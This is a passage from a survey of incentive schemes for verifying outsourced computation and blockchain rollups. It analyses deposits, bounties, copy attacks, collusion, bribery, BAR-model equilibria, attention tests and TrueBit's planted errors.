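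In Zhang and Wang's numerical example, adding a second validator hardly helps against a single cheating asserter and nearly doubles the extra computing, but it removes the equilibrium in which everyone cheats. Keeping one validator and paying it a bounty can do the same with less computing. Under their rules, a dishonest server loses 150C, and the user gets a third of that. A bounty of slightly more than 0.8C, paid from the rest, would be enough.

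Honest computation is harder to incentivize when answers are short, because a node that cheats often gets the same result as an honest one. If this happens with probability q, the left side of the condition becomes R_V(1 − 1/n)(1 − q). Suppose each validator normally gets 1.2C. If the smaller model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, at least three validators are needed. For a free guess that is right 99% of the time, it would take 85.

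### Guessing what the others will do

Strangers who never communicate have to guess what the others will do. If there are two equilibria, an asserter who expects others to cheat may cheat too, even though it would compute honestly if it expected them to be honest.

In the example with two asserters and no bounty, computing is better as long as the other asserter computes with a probability of more than 10%, so even an asserter who thinks the other is fairly likely to skip the computation would compute. This is the incentive condition for random audits, p(R + S) > C, with the other asserter as the auditor.

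The asserter in Proof of Sampling has less reason for confidence, because the protocol rarely orders a check, and a check by a node running the same cheap model is useless. If a share x of the validators run that model, an asserter prefers the full one only if

p(1 − x)(R + S) > C − c'.

The next table uses Zhang and Wang's reward and deposit, one validator, and a model that costs a fifth as much to run and never gives the right answer.

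| Checking rate | Share of cheating validators at which an asserter also cheats |
|---|---|
| 0.735% | 28% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 10% | 95% |

At the recommended rate, an asserter who thinks that a third of the validators run the cheap model will run it too. A validator, by contrast, will run it only if it expects more than 99.5% of asserters to do so. If 80% of nodes ran the cheap model, they would therefore earn more by switching back to the full one whenever they served as validators. Asserters would then have to switch as well.

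This changes if a node can't tell whether its job is a check. It then has to use the same model for both kinds of job, and cheating becomes the better choice once about 64% of the others cheat. Hiding the checks protects a network against a single clever cheat, but it also makes it easier for the whole network to get stuck in the cheating equilibrium. A network of honest nodes is unlikely to drift there by itself, but a network could start there if a popular software package for node operators used the smaller model by default.

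Economists call a set of rules a full implementation if every equilibrium leads to a desirable outcome (Yan 2024, *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*). Unwanted equilibria are an old problem in the theory of employment contracts. *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover 2012) explains that the cheapest contract for several risk-averse employees typically creates more than one equilibrium. The employees may prefer one that the employer didn't intend, such as one where everyone shirks, and can settle on it without communicating, which Glover calls tacit collusion.

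Glover derives the contract for an employer who audits two employees and wants working to be each one's dominant strategy. The contract should pay an employee most when the audits indicate that this employee worked and the other shirked. The standard contract ignores the other employee's audit because it carries no information about this employee's effort. Glover's contract uses it because evidence that one employee shirked suggests that both may be in the bad equilibrium, where the reward for working has to be largest. The bounty of Belenkiy and colleagues also rewards honest work most when the other worker shirks.

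Joel Demski and David Sappington proposed a similar remedy in 1984. It makes the desired behaviour a dominant strategy for one of two employees, but it costs the employer money. *Stopping agents from "cheating"* (1988) describes a free alternative, in which the employer gives one employee extra options for signalling that the other is cheating. Under the payments the employer sets, the only equilibrium is one in which neither cheats. In outsourced computation, an asserter signals that another has cheated by submitting a different result, and arbitration can confirm the cheating.

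The Minimal Refereed Mechanism in *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) also has a single equilibrium, without requiring deposits. Two asserters privately submit their answer, the number of steps and a hash of the whole computation. If their submissions match, each gets its computing costs plus a small profit. If they differ, arbitration decides who wins. A winner gets about twice as much as it would for matching, and a loser gets nothing.

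An example shows why a winner's reward is doubled. Suppose the full cost is 1 and the profit 0.2, so that matching results earn 1.2 each and a winner earns 2.4. If both asserters cheat and their results match, each earns at most 1.2, but one who computes instead wins 2.4 and keeps 1.4 after costs. If both cheat and their results differ, at most one normally wins, so at least one earns 1.2 or less on average and would also do better by computing. This example leaves out the cost of answering the arbitrator's questions. Kong and colleagues prove that computing correctly is the only equilibrium, even if the asserters can use mixed strategies. They note that honesty is not a dominant strategy in their mechanism, though it is in that of Belenkiy and colleagues. In Proof of Sampling with two validators, a lone honest validator also gets double its normal reward.

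Careless payment rules can create a cheating equilibrium even if wrong answers never match. Under Nix and Kantarcioglu's first contract, both clouds return their fee and pay a fine if their answers differ, even if one of the answers is correct. By the paper's payoff formulas, a cloud that expects the other to cheat does better by cheating too, since it will pay the fine either way and cheating saves it the computation. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which both clouds cheat, unless the fine is so high that clouds expecting it would refuse the job. Nix and Kantarcioglu prove that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one.

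### Copying a submitted result

The analysis so far assumes that asserters choose their results without seeing each other's. By default, this isn't true when a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain and pays out money by fixed rules) compares the results. Submissions to a public blockchain are visible to everyone, so the second asserter can submit a copy of the first one's answer.

*Smart Contracts for Incentivized Outsourcing of Computation* (Küpçü and Safavi-Naini, 2021) calls this the copy attack and shows that it breaks all earlier incentive schemes with proofs of correctness once a smart contract runs them. A copied result always matches the original, so the copier never pays a fine.

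In the example with a reward, deposit and bounty of 5 each, copying earns the second asserter 5 for certain. Computing earns it 4, plus the bounty if the first asserter cheated, so computing pays only if the first cheats at least 20% of the time. The first asserter gains by cheating if the second computes less than 10% of the time. These thresholds are the same as in the two-by-two game at the start, so the equilibrium is also the same, and 18% of results are wrong and go unnoticed. The verifier's dilemma returns despite the bounty because a copier is in the same position as a validator who approves without checking.

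Küpçü and Safavi-Naini's solution combines a reward, a fine and a bounty with two lightweight protocols for checking the asserters' responses. They prove that the resulting game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both asserters compute the result correctly. Copying is still possible under their solution, but it is unprofitable. *Delegate* (Biçer and Küpçü, 2026) instead uses commitments to protect the submissions, and allows more than two asserters.

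The basic method is called commit-then-reveal and has three steps:

1. Each asserter computes its result, picks a long random number, and sends the contract a hash of the result, the number and its own address on the blockchain.
2. After the deadline for hashes, each asserter sends the result and the random number.
3. The contract recomputes each hash to confirm that nobody has changed their result, and then compares the results.

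The random number hides the result. Without it, a copier facing a yes-or-no question could hash both possible answers and see which one matches. The address stops an asserter from copying another's hash, waiting for that asserter to reveal its result and random number, and then repeating them. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) proves that nobody copies a hash in equilibrium if it includes the sender's address. The method adds one message and a delay of one block.

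An asserter that cheated might still refuse to reveal its result after seeing that the other asserter revealed a different one, so the contract has to treat silence as a wrong result. If the client wants to keep the answer private, the asserters can skip revealing their results and use a cryptographic proof that shows only whether the two hidden values are equal, as Newcastle University describes for two clouds.

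Commit-then-reveal stops asserters from copying unrevealed answers, but it can't stop two of them from independently committing to the same wrong answer. It also fails when copying an old answer is good enough, as in Bittensor, a blockchain network where validators score providers of AI services and other digital goods. The network pays a validator more the closer its scores are to the consensus, an average weighted by the validators' deposits. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that many large validators waited for the others' scores and submitted the weighted median. They earned more per unit of deposit than honest validators because the median predicts the consensus better than any one validator's own assessment.

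Bittensor now lets the organisers of each market encrypt the scores for a fixed period, so a copier sees only old ones. This works if the quality of the providers changes in the meantime. If it hardly changes, old scores are still accurate enough to copy profitably, and Bittensor itself says nothing can prevent this. A client has the same problem if its inputs repeat or the answer is nearly always "no", but otherwise avoids it by sending new inputs each time.

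### Auctions and posted rewards

If results come with a cryptographic proof, matching wrong answers are no longer a danger, but the client still has to choose how to pay. *V3rified* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2024) compares auctions, where asserters bid a cost and a delivery time, with posted rules, where the client announces in advance how it will divide the reward among those who deliver. The paper studies how soon the first result arrives and how many asserters deliver one, which matters to a client who doesn't want to depend on one supplier. It doesn't show which method produces correct computation, because it assumes that the client can detect wrong results with little computation and that nobody can copy.

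Gong and colleagues judge posted rules by their worst equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose a client has a budget of 1 and two asserters have costs of 0.3 and 0.7. The budget could cover both, but if the client splits it equally among those who deliver, the asserter with the cost of 0.7 would get only 0.5 and would stay out. Gong and colleagues prove that an equal split always attracts at least half as many asserters as the budget could cover, and that no posted rule can guarantee more in every case. For large numbers of asserters, paying faster ones somewhat more raises the guarantee to about 63%, the most possible.

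An auction can guarantee both several asserters and a useful limit on the delay, which no posted rule can do because a fast but expensive asserter may stay out. In the proposed auction, each chosen asserter receives roughly the next-higher bid, and the client includes a fast bidder. If the budget could cover ten asserters and the client aims for three, at least two deliver, and the first result comes as early as it would from the best possible group of three.

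Bidding honestly is an equilibrium of this auction, but it isn't a dominant strategy. Gong and colleagues prove that auctions where honest bidding is dominant can't guarantee more than half of the possible asserters, the same limit as for posted rules. They judge posted rules by their worst equilibrium and their own auction by its honest one, so the auction's advantage depends on bidders expecting each other to bid honestly.

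## Collusion, bribery and participants who want to do harm

A Nash equilibrium rules out profitable deviations by one player at a time, but two players could still both earn more by agreeing to change their strategies together. When a protocol checks results by random recomputation, a group can gain because its members sometimes check each other. Zhang and Wang allow for this by assuming that one party controls at most a fraction r of the nodes, which leads to their condition p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).

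### One owner with many nodes

The table applies this condition to their reward of 1.2C and deposit of 150C. It also shows how many nodes the group needs if 900 other nodes are independent, and how much money the group has to lock up.

| Colluding fraction r | Checking probability needed | Nodes in the group | Locked deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74% | 100 | 15,000C |
| 50% | 1.3% | 900 | 135,000C |
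| 90% | 6.6% | 8,100 | 1,215,000C |
| 99% | 66% | 89,100 | 13,365,000C |

The required checking rate rises slowly at first as more nodes collude. Even if half of them do, the protocol only has to recompute about one result in 76. If more than 99.3% collude, no checking rate is high enough. Assigning more validators to each check doesn't reduce the computing needed to deter large groups. Against a group with 90% of the nodes, using two validators per check lowers the required checking rate to 3.5% but raises the extra computing from 6.6% to 6.9%.

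The protocol can't observe r. If its designer allows for 10% and one owner has 50%, that owner gains 0.44C per job by cheating and will cheat on every job it gets, which is half of them. Anyone can join Zhang and Wang's network, so one person can register many nodes under different names, which is called a Sybil attack. If identities are free, as in volunteer computing, r can come close to 1. If each node requires a deposit, an attacker who wants half of the nodes has to lock up as much money as everyone else combined. But an attacker gets the deposits back if nobody catches it cheating, so it loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere.

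Large groups can also take over the arbitration. If a verdict needs votes from two-thirds of all nodes, as in Zhang and Wang's version for AI inference, a group with more than a third of the nodes can block any verdict, and a group with two-thirds can clear itself and take an honest node's deposit. The last two rows of the table therefore apply only if someone else arbitrates.

*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2013) models colluding groups, including groups of identities with one owner. An honest group computes the result once and all its members submit it, while a cheating group agrees on a wrong answer. The client sometimes verifies the answers and otherwise accepts the majority's. If the client must always get the right answer and can choose only how many workers to hire, it does best to hire one. This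 holds even if nobody coordinates, because the model assumes that all cheats give the same wrong answer. An arbitrarily small chance of verification is enough with volunteers, but with paid contractors the client may have to verify a large share of the results.

### Why protocols burn part of a deposit

Many protocols pay a slashed deposit to whoever exposes the false result. If a protocol pays out the whole deposit, a cheat with a second identity can wait until somebody is about to challenge its result and then challenge it first. This may be possible on a public blockchain because others can see a challenge before it takes effect. The cheat then gets its deposit back through its second account and loses only the reward and some fees. The honest validator who found the error gets nothing, so it has less reason to check next time.

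To prevent this, protocols burn part of the deposit, meaning they destroy it. If they burn a share β, a cheat who challenges itself still loses βS. In the worst case, where the cheat always wins the race, the incentive condition without other collusion becomes

p(R + βS) > C.

With Zhang and Wang's reward and deposit, the required checking rate is 0.66% if the protocol burns everything and 1.3% if it burns half. If it burns nothing, the rate rises to 83% because only the reward is at stake.

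Burning more of a cheater's deposit leaves less to pay honest challengers. This matters most in optimistic rollups, where validators check only because they hope to win a bounty. Proof of Sampling pays validators for every check, so it could burn nearly the whole deposit. Zhang and Wang instead give a third of it to the user who received the false answer and don't specify what happens to the rest. Paying the user works as well as burning, unless the user is the cheater's accomplice.

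A bounty can make deliberate errors profitable. Someone who holds both copies of a job can submit one right answer and one wrong one, losing R + S on the wrong one and collecting the bounty for the right one. The bounty therefore has to be smaller than R + S. Theorem 6 of Belenkiy and colleagues allows bounties above this limit when answers are easy to guess. For a reward of 5 and a guess that is right 99% of the time, it requires a bounty of at least 500 but allows any fine above zero.

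### Contracts against collusion between two clouds

Separate companies are harder to coordinate than one owner's nodes, because each would like to betray the other. In *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) use this temptation to design contracts for a client who gives the same job to two clouds. They use only two because, in their examples, moving to Amazon's cloud saved companies 50% to 69% of their computing costs, and paying for a third cloud would use up most or all of that saving.

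The first contract, the Prisoner's contract, works like the bounty scheme of Belenkiy and colleagues, except that when the results differ, a trusted third party recomputes the job for a fee A. The cheater's deposit S covers this fee, and the honest cloud gets the remaining S − A as its bounty. The table gives one cloud's payoff when C = 1, R = 1.2, A = 3 and S = 10.

| | The other cloud computes | The other sends the agreed wrong answer |
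|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| **Send the agreed wrong answer** | −10 | 1.2 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma if S > C + A. Dong and colleagues prove that the game then has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which both clouds compute. A sequential equilibrium is a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium, where each choice must also be the best at its point in the game, given what the player believes about earlier moves.

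The clouds can escape the dilemma if they can make binding promises. In the second contract, the Colluder's contract, they do this with a secret smart contract of their own. The cloud that proposes the collusion, the ringleader, offers the other a bribe B, and each locks up a further deposit T. A cloud that doesn't send the agreed wrong answer loses T to the one that does. The ringleader gains from the arrangement if B < C, since the bribe then costs less than the work it avoids. The second deposit must satisfy

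T > R − C + 2S − A − B,

which makes it best for each cloud to keep the agreement whatever the other does. In the example, a bribe of 0.5 requires T to be more than 16.7. With T = 17, the ringleader earns 0.7 and its partner 1.7. A partner that betrays the ringleader earns 7.2 from the client but loses 17. Under the three conditions, the only sequential equilibrium is for both clouds to collude, and the client accepts a wrong answer.

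Offering a larger reward for honesty wouldn't settle the matter, because the clouds could respond with a larger T. The third contract, the Traitor's contract, therefore rewards a cloud for reporting the collusion while appearing to take part in it. It works as follows:

1. The ringleader signs the Colluder's contract.
2. Before signing it too, the other cloud reports the plan and signs the Traitor's contract with the client.
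3. The traitor sends the agreed wrong answer under the Prisoner's contract, so it keeps its deposit T, and gives the client the right answer under the Traitor's contract.
4. The client calls in the third party even though the two public answers match.
5. Both clouds lose their deposits S, but the client pays the traitor R + 2S − A, which covers its loss and adds a reward.

In the example, the traitor ends up with 7.7, including the bribe, compared with 1.7 for staying loyal. The ringleader loses 10.5. The client collects 20 in deposits and pays 3 for the arbitration and 18.2 to the traitor, so it gets the right answer for 1.2, the price of hiring one cloud. Only the first cloud to report gets this deal. A cloud that reports a made-up plot loses the arbitration fee, so false reports are unprofitable if the other cloud is honest.

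A ringleader who foresees all this never proposes collusion. Dong and colleagues prove that, under the same three conditions, the full game has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which nobody initiates collusion and both clouds compute, so the client never has to pay a traitor. In their 2017 tests on Ethereum, each contract cost less than a dollar in transaction fees.

The proof covers only this particular Colluder's contract. Dong and colleagues argue that a counter-contract would be pointless, since after arbitration a cloud's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But the clouds could make their own deposits depend on whether arbitration happens, which is visible on the blockchain. Suppose their contract destroys both deposits T and the bribe whenever two matching answers go to arbitration. A traitor would then get 7.2 from the client but lose 17, so it would do better to stay loyal,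 and collusion would be profitable again. The client could respond by sending some matching answers to arbitration at random, but it would then be paying for audits, which hiring two clouds was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When duplicate work beats direct audits

A client who suspects collusion can also hire one asserter and audit it. *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) compares the two approaches. In its model, colluders can exchange information and agree on a wrong answer, but can't bind each other to the agreement.

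Without a bounty, duplicate work is never the cheapest contract. Two colluders behave like one asserter, but the client pays both. The client can drop one and audit the other at the same overall rate, which saves a reward without weakening the incentive.

A bounty for the honest asserter can make duplicate work cheaper. As in the contracts for a single asserter, a is the cost of an audit and S_max the largest fine the client can collect. A client who audits one asserter then pays C + aC/(C + S_max) on average. Two asserters who compute honestly cost 2C. The second figure is lower if

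S_max < a − C.

Duplicate work is therefore cheaper for the client when fines are small and audits are expensive. If C = 1, a = 3 and S_max = 1, the client pays 2.5 with audits and 2 with duplicate work. If S_max is 5 instead, the client pays 1.5 with audits. The client has to duplicate every job, because colluders can compare jobs, and an asserter that knows no one else has its job would cheat.

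The client must also be able to audit enough disputed results to make the bounty credible, although it never pays a bounty if both asserters are honest. The audit capacity it needs depends on the payment rule. With S_max = 1 and a bounty of 10, one of their schemes, which pays both asserters the normal reward if the client doesn't audit a disagreement, requires the capacity to audit half of all jobs. In their most general version, where the client chooses what to pay in these cases, a capacity of about 18% is enough.

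Khouzani and colleagues acknowledge that enforceable agreements would change the analysis, because colluders could plan for one of them to win the bounty and share it. In the scheme that requires a 50% audit capacity, the client audits half of the disagreements. Two asserters who deliberately disagree then earn 4.5 together, compared with 2 for agreeing on a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues make the same criticism of relying on bounties alone. Their own contract is safe from deliberate disagreement, because the honest cloud's bonus is smaller than the deposit the other cloud loses.

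### Bribes and gains from outside

The analysis so far assumes that the asserter gains from cheating only by saving the cost of computing. A false result can be worth much more to someone else, such as a competitor of the client or a borrower whose loan application an AI model is assessing.

A protocol designed to deter laziness gives little protection against bribes. In Zhang and Wang's example, an honest asserter earns 0.2C per job, and one that makes up its answers earns 0.09C on average at a checking rate of 0.735%, so a bribe of about 0.11C makes cheating more profitable. If the protocol checks 10% of results, the bribe must be about 14C. If the false answer takes as much work to produce as the right one, the bribe must also cover C.

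Zhang and Wang's Theorem 1 covers outside gains through its terms for the profit from fraud. Suppose a false result brings the asserter an extra G if it goes undetected. With one validator per check, the condition becomes

p > (C + G)/((1 − r)(R + S + G)).

| Outside gain G | Checking probability needed, with 10% collusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74% |
| 10C | 7.6% |
| 100C | 45% |
| 1,000C | 97% |

If the asserter gains more than about 1,350C from fraud, even checking every result won't deter it, because one check in ten goes to a colluding validator who will confirm the fraud. This limit falls to about 135C if the asserter keeps the gain even when a check exposes the fraud, for example because the user has already acted on the answer.

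Dong and colleagues exclude outside payments from their model and suggest countering them with a larger deposit. The necessary increase depends on how often the client compares results. Their client always compares two answers, so a briber has to persuade both clouds. If the briber offers each cloud X for the same wrong answer, a deposit above C + A + X makes betrayal more profitable than the bribe, so the deposit only has to grow by X. With random checks, the deposit has to grow much faster. Zhang and Wang's deposit would have to rise from 150C to about 11,100C to deter a gain of 100C with a 1% checking rate and 10% collusion.

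### Workers who accept losses

Some participants want to do damage even if it costs them money. Incentives can't make them honest, but can limit how much damage they can afford. Belenkiy and colleagues use a running balance, so a malicious worker has to pay its fines out of its earnings.

Let y be the share of its answers that are wrong, and P the chance that the client catches a wrong answer. The worker earns R on every answer except those the client catches, where it loses S. Its balance doesn't shrink as long as R − yP(R + S) is at least zero, so

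y ≤ R/(P(R + S)).

This is Theorem 7 in the paper, written there as y ≤ 1/(P + d), where d is P times the ratio of the fine to the reward. The next table uses the earlier reward of 5 and checking rate of 10%. Its last column assumes that 5% of workers are malicious.

| Deposit | Largest share of wrong answers a malicious worker can afford | Wrong answers the client accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 4.5% |
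| 45 | 100% | 4.5% |
| 245 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 495 | 10% | 0.45% |
| 4,995 | 1% | 0.045% |

At a deposit of 5, where a rational asserter is indifferent, a malicious worker who is always wrong earns 4 per job, as much as an honest one. A deposit of 45, which follows from Belenkiy and colleagues' rule for rational workers, still lets the malicious worker break even. In Zhang and Wang's example, such a worker makes a small profit. Limiting sabotage can therefore require a much larger deposit than deterring rational cheats.

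The bound is somewhat too high because it leaves out the cost of the jobs the worker does correctly. With a deposit of 495 and C = 1, the share of wrong answers the worker can afford falls from 10% to 8%. A saboteur with money of its own can top up its balance, so the theorem doesn't limit its wrong answers. It only shows that each one costs the saboteur an average of P(R + S) in lost rewards and fines.

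Malicious workers who collude can do two kinds of damage, and Theorem 8 covers one of them, getting the client to accept a false answer. Suppose the colluders make up a share g of all workers, and the client gives each job to m workers chosen at random and checks only when their answers differ. The client then accepts a false answer only if all m workers are colluders, which has a probability of at most g^m. If 10% of workers collude, this limit is 1% with two workers per job and 0.01% with four.

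The group can also waste the client's time by causing disagreements. One member sends a wrong answer, and any others on the same job send the right one and collect their rewards. On average, the group has gm members on a job and could earn gmR. Each deliberate disagreement costs it R + S, so it can afford to cause one on at most a share

gm/(1 + S/R)

of all jobs. This is equivalent to their Theorem 9. With g = 10% and a deposit nine times the reward, the group can force a check on 2% of jobs if two workers do each job, and on 4% if four do. Hiring more workers per job makes it harder to slip a false answer past the client but easier to waste the client's time.

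### Malicious, altruistic and rational players together

Real networks probably contain Byzantine participants (who are malicious or faulty), altruistic ones (who follow the rules out of principle) and rational ones (who want to maximise their earnings). Computer scientists call this the BAR model. An ordinary Nash equilibrium assumes that everybody is rational. Reynouard and colleagues define a BAR Nash equilibrium, in which each rational player does the best it can given the other rational players' strategies, assuming that altruists follow the rules and malicious players do whatever hurts that player most. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

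A stricter concept, the BAR-strong equilibrium, also requires that no group of rational players up to a given size can gain by deviating together, and that malicious players can't make anyone else worse off. Such an equilibrium rarely exists. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between the two clouds, both players can always gain by cheating together.

Reynouard and colleagues also ask whether an equilibrium still holds when the number of players of each type changes, because nobody knows these numbers. They call an equilibrium locally stable if it holds under small changes, and globally stable if it holds for all numbers of malicious and rational players up to given limits.

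They apply this to a blockchain where validators vote on each new block. A block needs Q votes out of n, and validators who vote for an accepted block receive a reward. Everyone suffers a large loss if the network accepts an invalid block. This loss deters a validator from approving blocks unchecked only if a single vote can decide the outcome, so the verifier's dilemma arises here too. With 101 validators and Q = 51, honest checking is an equilibrium only if exactly 50 validators are malicious. If 49 are malicious, a rational validator can skip the check without affecting the result, and if 51 are, they can approve invalid blocks by themselves. If the network requires two-thirds of the votes, as many networks do, honest checking is never an equilibrium.

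Fining validators who approve an invalid block makes honest checking locally stable only if some validators are malicious, because without the invalid blocks they propose, nobody would ever pay a fine. The malicious share of validators has to be at least the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is 0.1% if the fine is 1,000 times the cost. Deliberately adding invalid blocks makes honest checking globally stable, even without malicious validators. If there are n validators and a block needs Q votes, this holds with up to n − Q malicious validators, or 33 out of 101 if a block needs 68 votes. A larger group can stop every valid block from being approved, so nobody earns a reward and rational validators stop working.

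In the preprint, some mixes of players still allow another equilibrium in which rational validators neither check nor vote. According to the abstract of the 2025 journal version by Reynouard and colleagues, honesty is the only globally stable equilibrium once the protocol includes both fines and deliberate errors.

Rational validators could still form a coalition in which one member checks each block and tells the others how to vote. This saves them money, but one malicious member could trick the coalition into approving an invalid block. Reynouard and colleagues find that paying part of each fine to the accuser breaks up such coalitions, because a member can profit by misleading the others and then reporting them. This makes honest checking a BAR-strong equilibrium when validators play only once. Reynouard and colleagues point out that when validators play repeatedly, the coalition can punish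 a traitor by excluding it, and the lost savings may outweigh its share of the fine. The protocol also has to burn the rest of the fine if the accuser could be another identity of the validator who pays it.

The definition may be too optimistic for protocols that recompute results. It assumes that rational players expect malicious players to do whatever hurts the rational players most, which for an asserter considering cheating would mean exposing the false result. But a malicious validator who wants to harm the client would rather confirm it. If asserters can find such validators, malicious validators should be counted in the colluding fraction r, even if they ask for nothing in return.

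## Paying validators to show that they checked

Reynouard and colleagues' deliberate errors keep validators honest because any check might find an error. Random recomputation also makes checking profitable when nobody cheats, but it leaves most results unchecked. An optimistic rollup needs validators to check nearly every claim, so their pay has to depend on something that only a validator who did the work can produce.

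### Attention tests

Mamageishvili and Felten propose a test in which a validator occasionally has to post a short message, but can't tell whether a message is due until it has computed f(x). The test works as follows:

1. Each validator picks a secret number v and publishes g^v, where g is a fixed public element of a mathematical group. In a suitable group, nobody can feasibly work out v from g^v.
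2. For each claim, the asserter computes f(x), picks a new secret number u, and publishes x, g^u and a hash of x, g^u and f(x). The hash serves as a commitment to the result.
3. The validator computes f(x) and combines its own secret with g^u to get g^(uv). It then hashes g^(uv) together with f(x). If the hash, read as a number, is below a fixed threshold, the validator has to post a message. Otherwise, it has to stay silent.
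4. A validator whose result doesn't fit the asserter's hash challenges the claim.
5. If a validator responded wrongly, the asserter can prove it by publishing u. Once f(x) is confirmed, a smart contract repeats the calculation and takes the validator's deposit. The asserter gets half, and the contract burns the rest.

Only the asserter and the validator can compute g^(uv), so validators can't tell which of the others have to post. The threshold sets how often a validator has to post a message.

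The asserter has to keep f(x) secret until the validators have responded, or they could copy it. A rollup's result is a long hash that nobody can guess, so the commitment in step 2 hides it well. If the result were only a yes or no, validators could find it out as easily as from a commitment made without a random number, so f(x) would have to include something unpredictable, such as Belenkiy and colleagues' hash of the intermediate states.

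Let t be the probability that a message is due, B the payment for posting it, k the cost of posting and L the validator's deposit. A validator who checks earns t(B − k) − C on average. One who neither checks nor posts loses tL. The incentive condition is therefore

t > C/(B − k + L).

If the deposit could earn a fraction ρ of its value per claim elsewhere, the participation condition is

t > (C + ρL)/(B − k).

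The participation condition is stricter whenever there is a deposit, because its numerator is larger and its denominator smaller. If there is no deposit, the two conditions are the same, since a validator who does nothing earns what it would earn by staying out.

The table assumes that a check costs $1, a post costs $0.50, the rollup makes one claim an hour, and money earns 5% a year elsewhere.

| Deposit | Payment per test | Test rate for honest checks | Test rate for validators to join | Average pay per claim |
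|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | 10.5% | 10.5% | $1.05 |
| 0 | $100 | 1.01% | 1.01% | $1.01 |
| 0 | $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | $1.00 |
| $100,000 | $100 | 0.001% | 1.58% | $1.58 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | 0.0009% | 0.016% | $1.57 |

The protocol has to test at the higher of the two rates, so a deposit only increases what it pays. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore find it optimal to require no deposit and to pay a very large sum very rarely. With rarer tests, the protocol pays for fewer posts, and the average payment approaches C, the cost of a check alone.

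They reject this optimum as impractical because a protocol can't pay out an arbitrarily large sum at once. Validators would also dislike the long waits between payments. With a payment of $10,000, the average wait for a test is more than a year, and about 42% of validators would go a whole year without pay. A validator with electricity bills, or one who suspects the protocol will run out of money, would want smaller, more frequent payments.

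Having no deposit also fails for a reason that the model leaves out. A lazy validator could post a message on every claim without checking any of them. It would then collect every payment and, with no deposit, lose only the cost of posting. In the second row of the table, it would make about 50 cents per claim while an honest validator broke even. Honest checking is better than blind posting only if

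(1 − t)(L + k) > C.

In the example, a deposit of just over 50 cents meets this condition, so the right deposit is small but not zero. The asserter's half must also cover the cost of reporting a wrong post.

A validator can pass an attention test without computing f(x) itself, because the test only checks that it knows the result. Validators could share one computation or take the result from the asserter. The asserter could send them correct results for months, so that they passed every test, and then make a false claim and send them a false result to match. Validators who relied on the asserter's data would find nothing wrong.

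### Tests for existing rollups

Mamageishvili and Felten's test adds new functions to a rollup, which they acknowledge is usually undesirable. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes a simpler test that uses data rollups already produce. A rollup summarises all its balances in a Merkle tree, where each hash combines the two hashes below it. The asserter publishes only the top hash, called the state root. In a small share of rounds, the rollup's smart contract requires one randomly chosen validator to submit the two hashes directly below the root. A validator who has kept up with the rollup knows these hashes, but nobody can work them out from the root alone.

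The validator answers with two hashes, which the contract checks with a single hash calculation. If they produce the asserter's root, the validator passes. If the validator doesn't answer in time, it pays a penalty. If the hashes produce a different root, either the asserter or the validator must be wrong, and the contract starts a dispute, so the test can also expose a false claim.

Lee finds that validators stay attentive and asserters stay honest with tests in fewer than 1% of rounds and penalties under $1,000. To see why this can be enough, suppose the contract tests one of ten validators in 1% of rounds and the penalty is $1,000. A validator who never checks then loses $1 per round on average, which equals the cost of a check in the rollup example. Because the incentive comes from a penalty, validators need another source of income to meet the participation condition.

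In Lee's test, unlike the hash-based one, the validator learns that it has been chosen before it has to do any work, so a lazy validator could wait for a test before computing anything. To prevent this, the deadline must be too short to finish the work after being chosen. This is easier to arrange in a rollup than for separate jobs, because a validator that has been idle for weeks must catch up on all the transactions it missed. Even with a short deadline, a lazy validator could ask someone else for the two hashes.

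In *Proof of Diligence*, Sheng, Rana and colleagues (2024) describe a network of validators, called watchtowers, that are paid to continuously submit proofs that they have verified a rollup's claims. They prove that the incentives are secure if the watchtowers are rational and satisfy a "mild rational independence assumption". They have already deployed the network for several optimistic rollups.

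### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner's protocol, TrueBit, pays jackpots for finding planted errors. To plant an error, the protocol pays the asserter for a wrong answer and penalises it for a right one.

The arithmetic is the same as for an attention test without a deposit. If a share e of results contains planted errors and the jackpot is J, checking pays when

eJ > C.

With one planted error per thousand tasks, the jackpot has to be more than 1,000 times the cost of a check. If five validators find the error and split the jackpot, it has to be more than 5,000 times that cost. On average, the protocol still pays each validator at least the cost of a check on each task, so planted errors don't make checking cheaper. Each planted error also causes a dispute, and the client has to wait for the right answer.

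Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of TrueBit, because people will look for ways to win the large prizes without checking. To deter validators from challenging without checking, a failed challenge has to cost more than a check. The errors also have to look random to validators.

The asserter is harder to guard against because it knows which errors are forced. It could claim the jackpot through a second identity or sell the information to a validator. It could also pass off an attempted fraud as a forced error so that validators would ignore it. TrueBit therefore needs further rules to keep asserters from revealing forced errors early or lying about them.

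A client could plant the errors instead, but it might tip off a friendly validator, and a protocol that plants them for the client can't keep them secret on a public blockchain. Zhao and colleagues point out that planted errors work well against lazy validators, but that when a validator reports a result as false, somebody has to check whether it is. Without a trusted party, the protocol needs extra steps such as a committee vote.

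*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping forced errors and jackpots. Instead, several asserters each compute the result and submit it with a "proof of independent execution". For this proof, an asserter saves a snapshot of the machine's state at every step, combines the snapshots with a private secret in a Merkle tree, and submits the top hash. It must also reveal one randomly chosen snapshot and show that the snapshot belongs to the tree. The secret makes each asserter's hash different, so copying another's hash is useless. To skip the computation, an asserter would need all of another's snapshots, which contain far more data than the answer.

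### Paying validators by comparing their reports

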